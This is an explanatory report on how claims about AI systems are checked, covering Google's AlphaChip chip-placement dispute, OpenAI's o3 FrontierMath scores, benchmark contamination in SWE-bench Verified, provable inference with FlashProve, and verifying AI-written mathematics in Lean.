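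The team first trained the program for 48 hours on 20 blocks from TPUs, Google's chips for running AI. This stage is called pre-training. They then gave it up to six more hours on each of five TPU blocks that were not among the first 20.

### How strong the comparisons were

Mirhoseini and colleagues described the results as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They compared the program's layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. On all five blocks, the slowest signal in the program's layout missed its deadline by less than in the engineers' layout. The program also used less wire on three blocks and less power on three. But when Mirhoseini and colleagues added up how late the signals were in each block, the engineers had the better total on three of the five, so the claim holds only if "comparable" includes those results.

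A claim to have beaten other methods means little if those methods were weak. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, objects that the *Nature* paper doesn't say how qualified the engineers used for comparison were or how hard they tried. He also criticises the use of RePlAce, a program from the University of California San Diego (UCSD). RePlAce works best when it can move millions of small components, but Google's team gave it clustered cells. The team had reported that clustering improved RePlAce's results, which weakens this objection.

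The third comparison was with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that lower the cost. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that raises the cost. The probability of accepting a rise of Δ is e^(−Δ/t), where t, called the temperature, falls during the run. With Δ = 0.0005, the probability is 61% when t is 0.001 and less than 1% when t is 0.0001. In Google's tests, simulated annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion on average than Google's method did.

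Google's researchers noted that simulated annealing had used more computing than their program, at 2,880 processor-hours per block against 1,920, counting a graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. But the figure for their program left out pre-training, which by the same method took 19,200 processor-hours (20 workers × 20 processors × 48 hours). Dividing that among the five test blocks raises the program's total to 5,760 processor-hours per block, twice the figure for simulated annealing. A company that reused the trained program on hundreds of blocks could reasonably ignore the pre-training.

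### What Google released

The original paper offered its code on "reasonable request". In January 2022 Google published a version called Circuit Training. *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement* (Mirhoseini and Goldie, 2022) presented it as an open-source version of the *Nature* method. Google released two parts, the proxy-cost calculation and the program that positioned the cells, only in compiled form, so outsiders could run them but not read their source code.

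Google has never released the 20 training blocks or the five test blocks, because the designs are confidential. The paper included some results for Ariane, a public processor design, but not in the main comparison with engineers. Outsiders could not test the pre-trained program described in the paper until September 2024, when Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of a pre-trained model and named the method AlphaChip.

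### The tests at UCSD

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran Circuit Training on three public processor designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each in two generations of manufacturing technology (45 nm and 12 nm), for six test cases. They compared its layouts with those from human experts, simulated annealing, RePlAce, a commercial tool and a newer program from Nvidia. The same commercial software then completed and measured every layout.

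The table shows the length of wire in the finished layouts, with Circuit Training's result set to 100 in each row. Lower is better.

| Test case | Human experts | Simulated annealing | Commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 70 | 84 | 63 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 87 | 102 | 83 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 106 | 93 | 87 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 64 | 73 | 59 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 89 | 99 | 82 |

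Circuit Training did better on measures other than wirelength. Its timing on the 45 nm Ariane was the best of any method, and its total timing shortfall was smaller than simulated annealing's in four of the six cases. It also narrowly beat RePlAce overall, which supports one of the *Nature* paper's claims. But it trained for 32 hours on the 45 nm Ariane, while the commercial tool finished in about three minutes.

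Simulated annealing also reached a lower proxy cost in four of the six cases, and in all 17 cases from an older set of IBM circuits. This is some of the strongest evidence against the program, because it was trained to minimise the proxy cost.

Cheng and colleagues then examined whether a lower proxy cost meant a better chip. They took 15 Ariane layouts, which form 105 pairs. Their correlation figures imply that the layout with the lower proxy cost had less wire in 66 pairs and used less power in 55. The result for power is barely better than chance. However, they included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, and restricting a sample to good scores usually makes a correlation look weaker.

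### Three things called replication

In December 2022 Jeff Dean, the *Nature* paper's senior author, said at a conference that Andrew Kahng's lab at UCSD had "also reproduced the results". Two months later, the lab released the study showing that other methods usually did better. Distinguishing the different meanings of "replication" makes Dean's remark easier to understand.

Rerunning the released code tests whether it gives the same output on someone else's computers. Cheng and colleagues did this for Ariane, and a Google engineer described their layout as "very close to ours". This confirmed that they had set up the program correctly for that case, but not that the layout was good, since a mediocre program also gives repeatable results.

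Rebuilding the method means writing a new program from the published description, which tests whether the description is complete. Lenat's thesis on AM failed this test, and the *Nature* paper also had gaps. It did not mention that the released program used an earlier, rough placement of components to group cells into clusters. It also gave 0.01 for the weights λ and γ, while a Google engineer advised Cheng and colleagues to use 0.5. In their runs on one IBM circuit, wirelength made up 73% of the proxy cost with the paper's weights and 6% with the recommended ones. A team that followed the paper exactly would therefore have built a program that optimized a very different objective.

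The most complete reimplementation took place inside Google. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that a separate Google team reproduced the results twice, first by rerunning the original code and then by writing its own version. That is good evidence against a simple bug or a lucky run, but the team worked for the same company and outsiders cannot examine the blocks it used. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt only the two compiled parts and the simulated-annealing program, and used Google's code for the rest.

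The main purpose of the UCSD study was to test whether Google's claim holds beyond the examples its researchers chose. Poor results on BlackParrot count against the broader claim by Mirhoseini and colleagues that their method could learn to place blocks it wasn't trained on, but they can't show that Google's figures for its five TPU blocks are wrong.

Nobody outside Google has published a rerun of the main comparison on the original five blocks. Released code alone is not enough for a rerun, which also requires the blocks.

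### Nature's review

Kahng had written a commentary in *Nature* to accompany the original paper, saying he expected the industry to try to replicate it. He later retracted the commentary. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question and began an investigation. A Google committee had declined to publish a critical paper by other employees, and an employee who had alleged fraud sued after the company fired them in 2022. The original paper's authors deny any misconduct.

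In April 2024, according to Goldie and colleagues, a *Nature* editor concluded that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the authors. Markov complained that the addendum's new results came from just one additional confidential block, and that Google had not said which designs it used to train the released model. Without knowing the training designs, outsiders can't rule out that a test design was among them.

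*Nature*'s decision is a reason to doubt the more serious accusations against the authors. But after the review, other researchers still lacked the means to repeat the comparison and had to take Google's figures on trust.

Both sides also had interests in the outcome. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the methods Google claimed to have beaten. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose having co-written one of the two critical studies he reviewed. These connections make Markov's article less independent than it appears, but they do not affect the UCSD measurements.

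### The authors' objections

Goldie and colleagues argued that Cheng and colleagues at UCSD had tested a weakened version of Google's method. The UCSD team responded with a larger study, in which they reran the tests with changes meant to answer the main objections. An engineering journal accepted the study in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

The most serious objection was that the UCSD team had not used pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, before it had seen a game. Pre-training could explain part of the gap, because in the *Nature* paper it produced better layouts sooner. But those benefits were to training time and proxy cost, and Google's researchers had not shown that pre-training improved the finished chip. Google also wrote in its notes on Circuit Training that training from scratch gave results "comparable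 or better" than the paper's pre-trained ones. The UCSD team could not have repeated the original pre-training in 2023, because the 20 TPU blocks used for it were secret.

In the new study, Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024, but simulated annealing and human experts still did better. The objection had some merit, because on an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed completely while the pre-trained model reached a usable layout. Simulated annealing still beat that layout with a fraction of the computing.

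Goldie and colleagues also objected that the UCSD team had used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and 26 processes to generate practice layouts instead of 512. Having fewer of these processes mainly slows training. Google's published run on Ariane took 14 hours and trained about 2.6 times as fast as the UCSD team's, so the team let the program train for about 36 hours. The team also cited a paper by Google researchers that recommended a setup with 8 graphics processors. In the new study, the team used 256 processes and found that adding more made training only slightly faster. Computing power therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the gap.

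The objection that training had stopped too early was stronger. Goldie and colleagues found that none of the four training records the UCSD team had published showed the program settling on a stable result, so more training might have improved those layouts. Cheng and colleagues later doubled the number of training rounds and made several attempts before recording a failure, but their overall conclusion did not change.

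The test cases also used older chip technology. Google's blocks were for processes below 7 nm, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities, so the weights in the proxy cost might need adjusting for older chips. That could plausibly explain some of the difference in finished layouts, but not why simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost when both methods used the same weights. Cheng and colleagues had tried three sets of weights on two IBM circuits, and simulated annealing did better every time. Their new study added 7 nm versions of the test designs, including Google's public version of Ariane, with similar results. These are still not TPU blocks, and a method could work unusually well on the designs it was developed on.

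On a smaller issue, the critics' later results moved closer to Goldie and colleagues' position. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues reported that the rough starting placement reduced the program's wirelength by 7–10%. Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived because it piled all the components on a single point, and they found no loss of quality when they removed the starting placement in a different way. When the UCSD team repeated its test with newer code, it no longer found the benefit.

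### Secrets on both sides

Google's best evidence that its program outperforms commercial tools is a blind test it ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. Google's program beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The test was well designed, but nobody else can repeat it, because the blocks are secret and the software licences prohibit Google from publishing a comparison that names the tools.

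The UCSD team also could not share all of its data, and published its 12 nm results only as ratios because the technology belongs to the manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed 45 nm design files and never received them. Cheng and colleagues maintained that their test designs were available to download, but a public design must go through several software steps before anyone can place it, and small differences in those steps can change the result. The team has since published all the code, scripts and data used in the new study.

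### Where the dispute stands

Cheng and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no outside group had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* paper's claims by November 2025. Other researchers have independently reproduced the new study's simulated-annealing results. This makes its comparison of simulated annealing with AlphaChip harder to dismiss, but they did not separately confirm AlphaChip's performance.

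Goldie and colleagues respond mainly by pointing to AlphaChip's use in real chips. They say Google used 10 of its layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, plus 7 in a general-purpose processor. The chip designer MediaTek announced in 2024 that it had extended the method for its most advanced chips. A company would be unlikely to risk an expensive chip on bad layouts, so this is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are fit to manufacture. It doesn't show that they are better than the layouts a modern commercial tool or a well-run simulated-annealing program would have produced for the same blocks.

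The paper has influenced other researchers. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven other learning-based placement methods published since 2021. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but criticises it for learning inefficiently from its attempts. The title suggests that some researchers still regard expert-level placement as a goal. The proxy cost also remains a problem. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that learning-based methods still commonly train on estimated wirelength because measuring the finished chip would take too long.

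Google could settle much of the dispute without publishing a TPU design. A neutral laboratory could sign a confidentiality agreement, receive the five original blocks and run AlphaChip, simulated annealing and a current commercial tool on them, using the same amount of computing for each. Engineers who didn't know which method had produced each layout could then rank the results, as they did in 2020. The laboratory would need permission from the commercial tool's maker to publish the scores, and Google would have to agree in advance not to block an unfavourable result.

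## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and who controls a benchmark

Outsiders could not rerun Google's chip-layout comparison because only Google had the test blocks. Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and ran the test independently. The worry here was instead that OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, owned the problems and had most of the answers.

### The December claim

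A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. But according to *bruce's Shortform*, a forum post that collects remarks about the benchmark, some problems are only at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A model could therefore get a respectable score without solving any of the hardest problems.

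OpenAI presented its o3 model in a livestream on December 20, 2024, about four months before customers could use it. Mark Chen, a senior research executive, said that every model then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. In that remark, Chen didn't say how many tokens or attempts this involved.

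The exact figure was 25.2%, according to posts collected by Lightnews. That November's version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and 25.2% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers, since 45 would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of problems.

### The January disclosure

Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI in an updated version of its paper. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems until January 2025, when it published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

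OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had all the statements and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known any of this. Epoch admitted that the contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that OpenAI's critics seized on the news.

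A developer that has the answers to a test can train a model on them. It can also use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which inflates the score more subtly. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. An OpenAI researcher went further and wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement.

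Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. The held-out set was still unfinished, so in January 2025 the evidence for the 25% score was a test OpenAI had run on its own model, using problems it owned.

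### The April score

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch reported that o3 had solved about 10% of the 290 private problems in its own test, or about 29 problems. Crouse (2025) contrasted this result with the December claim in *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more test-time computing, or a different set of problems, the 180 in the November version. OpenAI gave another reason, that the o3 it released was "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

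Chance alone is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap between a score of 25% on 180 problems and a score of 10% on 290. The standard errors of the two scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and the standard error of their difference is 3.7 points, so the gap is about four times as large as chance would typically produce.

The different problem sets probably explain only a few percentage points of the gap. Suppose Epoch kept the original 180 problems and added 110 new ones. If o3 had solved 45 of the old problems and none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%. If it had solved the new problems half as often as the old ones, it would have scored about 20%.

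There is much better evidence that the computing budget contributed to the gap. Chen had said that the 25% score depended on aggressive settings. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch later found. If the lower score came from the same model with less computing, the budget could explain nearly the whole gap.

Later tests by Epoch show how extra attempts can raise a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 exceptionally hard problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but eight (17%) in at least one of the two. When Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, each doubling of the number of runs tended to add fewer newly solved problems, and the share solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%.

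OpenAI's explanation shows that the model had changed, but not how much this lowered the score. If the December model had also scored about 10% with less compute, the change of model may have made little difference on this test. The effect of the harness is harder to assess because outsiders didn't know which one OpenAI had used in December.

OpenAI's access to the answers is another possible cause, though nobody has shown that it affected the score. The held-out problems, of which Epoch had 53 by March 2025, offered a way to check. If those 53 were among the 290 and no harder than the rest, about five of o3's 29 correct answers should have come from them. Getting none of them right would have been strong evidence of an unfair advantage, since chance would produce that result less than once in 300 tries, but getting two right would have been only weak evidence. Epoch's 10% figure covers all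 290 problems together, so it doesn't show how many of the correct answers came from the held-out set.

Chen's statement was probably true of the setup OpenAI had used. But customers who bought access to o3 in April could not assume that the model they got would solve a quarter of FrontierMath.

### The same name on different models

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, also tested both versions of o3. Its ARC-AGI benchmark consists of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In December 2024 the preview of o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's computing limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

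The same organisation ran both tests and controlled the questions, so a change of tester cannot explain the drop. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, and the foundation noted that every setting of the released model used less computing than the preview. Because the model and the amount of computing changed together, these scores can't show how much each contributed to the drop. A buyer who saw only the name "o3" would not have known about either change.

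Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused similar confusion that April. Meta advertised its high rating on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Maverick ranked second, but the version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had optimised for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

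Outsiders discovered the difference within days because they could run the released Maverick themselves and compare its answers with those on LMArena. They couldn't do the same with o3, which ran only on computers that OpenAI controlled.

### Proving which model answered

Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only the text it returns. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that this text does not reliably show which model produced it, even when the answer is good. A service that passes requests between companies could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the reply.

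Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. This fingerprint, called a commitment, is similar to the hashes that could have protected Deep Blue's logs. For each reply, the provider then produces a type of proof called a zkSNARK, which shows that the model with that fingerprint generated the reply. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

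It may seem impossible to check billions of calculations without repeating them, but a random test can catch an error much more cheaply. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Here is a small example of such a test:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The provider claims that A × B has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
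- The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by them gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that gives (63, 143).
- Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes.

If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given (63, 145) and exposed the error. The checker must choose the numbers after the provider has committed to an answer, because a dishonest provider who knew the numbers would be 1 and 2 could change 43 to 39 and 50 to 52 and still pass. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes 125 billion multiplications, while this test takes 75 million.

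FlashProve uses more advanced mathematics, but it also relies on random checks. The provider has to commit to a record of the calculation by hashing it, and the hash then determines which checks to make, so no live exchange of questions is needed. The checks refer to the commitment instead of the weights, so the weights can stay secret.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick. If LMArena had required proofs that matched the released weights, Meta could not have used the experimental version. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, describes a similar use for auditors, who need to know whether the model now running is the one outside evaluators tested.

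The FlashProve prototype is too limited for most current tests of AI models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it can prove about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor, and that checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 1,024 tokens as the maximum for a request. By comparison, McFadyen and colleagues' study of computing budgets raised the limit on FrontierMath from one million to ten million tokens per attempt.

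The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the design. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect proof would leave out much of what a benchmark score depends on. A developer could run a question a hundred times and submit only the best reply, with a valid proof. An evaluator can prevent this by sending each question once and requiring a proof for the first reply. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed combining the proofs for a whole set of questions into a certificate of the model's results, so that anyone could check the score without rerunning the test. But every proof would still be valid if the model had memorised the answers during training.

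### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the answers, and recommended that other developers stop using the test too. OpenAI had created this version of the coding test in 2024, after finding that many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

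In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model receives a description of a software bug and has to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

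Those 138 were unusually difficult cases, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If all of them were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best reported score of 80.9%.

The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct fixes. One test required a function called get_annotation, although that name wasn't in the task description. Other tests checked for more than the description included. For one task, the description covered a single bug, but the hidden tests also checked the fixes for two others.

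Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly request. In its reasoning trace, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the setting. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memory may not account for the whole increase, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

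To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could recall some of the material:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both a task and its fix when it had only the task's identification number.

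GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them while asking the questions. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases and reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are good evidence that all three companies' training data included some of the tasks or fixes. But OpenAI didn't report a count for each model, so the effect on the models' scores is unknown.

OpenAI created this test and called for its retirement, and it had an interest in how people measured coding ability. OpenAI's findings are more credible because they also count against its own models. It switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and less serious cases of contamination using the same method, and called for more privately written tests. Private tests are harder to leak, but as with FrontierMath, outsiders have to depend on whoever controls the questions.

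### FrontierMath since 2025

OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of FrontierMath, and Epoch now says so on its results page. In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the problems before they took part. OpenAI was no longer the project's only funder. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for Epoch's evaluations, and Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $70,000 grant in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to improve the benchmark.

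Epoch also strengthened the held-out set when it added Tier 4, a group of exceptionally hard problems on which it later tested GPT-5 Pro. For the original held-out set, Epoch had planned to give OpenAI the problem statements but not the solutions, so the company could still have hired mathematicians to solve them. In Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems from OpenAI. OpenAI had 28 others, and Epoch had made two more public. But when Epoch tests a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, it has to send even the withheld problems there.

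Keeping the problems private also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its benchmark page. The new version has 338 problems, down from 350, and only 12 are public. Both of o3's scores came from the earlier version, so they can't be compared directly with scores on the new one.

The errors may also have made the problems look harder for AI than they were. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* had estimated that the models of the time would never solve more than 70% of the problems, however many attempts they had. Some of the remaining problems may have been out of reach because they contained mistakes.

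In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). At least one model had then solved each problem at least once, which does not mean that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in a single run. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer do much to distinguish the best models. Epoch produces the scores on its results page, normally using the private problems. Outsiders can read logs of the models' work on the public ones.

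Epoch has since introduced a test that doesn't rely on secret answers. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has a fixed budget to prove or disprove each one, and Epoch has had the problems written in Lean so that a computer can check the proof. No company could have bought the answers in advance, because nobody had them. But once someone publishes a proof, later models may be able to copy it.

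## AI-written mathematics and claims checked from the output alone

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them.

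eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the mistake to a change of wording. The mathematician Mark Sellke had written that the ten problems were "listed as open", and Weil turned this into "previously unsolved". On Bloom's site, according to The Decoder, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. The researchers admitted the error, and most of the posts disappeared.

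Weil had in effect claimed that the solutions were both correct and new. Bloom agreed that the papers solved the problems, so only the claim of novelty failed. Checking the mathematics more carefully would not have exposed the mistake, because a proof can be correct without being new. Finding ten papers that a specialist had missed is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can solve an unsolved problem.

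OpenAI had a much better case in May 2026, when one of its unreleased models helped find a counterexample to Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Even Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in his sceptical article *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

### The October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

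OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on its construction. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Outsiders could not run the model, but they could read everything it had written, which is enough to check a mathematical result. For example, if someone claims that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how they were found.

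Checking a long proof is much harder than checking a multiplication. One paper in the release, on the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, and few people are qualified to referee it. But about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small example comes from de Moura's *Lean* (2026), a set of slides by the program's creator. The theorem is that the square of an odd number is odd. The author of the proof first defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, then states the theorem, then proves it:

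- Suppose n = 2k + 1.
- Then n × n = 4k² + 4k + 1.
- This equals 2 × (2k² + 2k) + 1, so n × n is odd.

Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, from earlier steps or from theorems it has already checked. It checks the algebra for every k at once, rather than trying a million odd numbers and finding no exception. If the last line had 2k² + k in the brackets, Lean would reject the proof. With n = 3, that line would give 7 instead of 9.

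A small part of Lean called the kernel determines whether a proof is valid. Everything else, including any AI, only proposes steps for the kernel to check. Authors can build on mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, instead of proving everything from scratch.

Until recently, writing proofs in this form took too long for most research. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI can now do much of the translation. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page OpenAI paper from September 2026, while OpenAI took 17 hours. Cook assumed 40 hours a page, a rule of thumb for textbooks, and multiplied by 20 because research papers are denser. The factor of 20 is a guess, but without it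 the estimate would still be 6,640 hours.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it seems, because a single error invalidated all three, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. The better reason to trust a Lean proof is that the kernel checks every step, including the signs.

### Matching the formal statement to the problem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the one in the paper.

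Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The faulty version refers to natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, but nobody can prove it. A misstatement is more dangerous when it is true and easier to prove than the original, because Lean will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

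The difficulty of this check varies widely. The main theorem of the zeta-function paper takes nine lines in Lean and uses mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. By contrast, the AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition would probably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false.

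Xena also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

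On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not done this systematically, though its author had no reason to expect failures. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, also carries a warning that people still need to check its formal statements.

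### Checking code from someone you don't trust

A dishonest author could try to change how Lean interprets a theorem, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator for such cases. The person checking writes the theorem in a separate file on a trusted computer, without relying on the author's code for its meaning. Comparator then builds the author's proof in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code from doing harm. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, a proof passes only if it establishes the statement the checker wrote, uses only the permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel.

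The kernel could contain a mistake, and Xena notes that Lean has had such a bug. Comparator can also run a second kernel that other programmers wrote, so that a false proof would have to get past both.

Anyone can do all this in principle, but checking a very large proof takes a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, produced in September 2026, came to 13 million lines. Xena's author tried to check it and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. A checker who didn't trust Anthropic's machine could have rented a similar one from someone else.

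### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs came with Lean versions. Another specialist, Lance Fortnow, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in the post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

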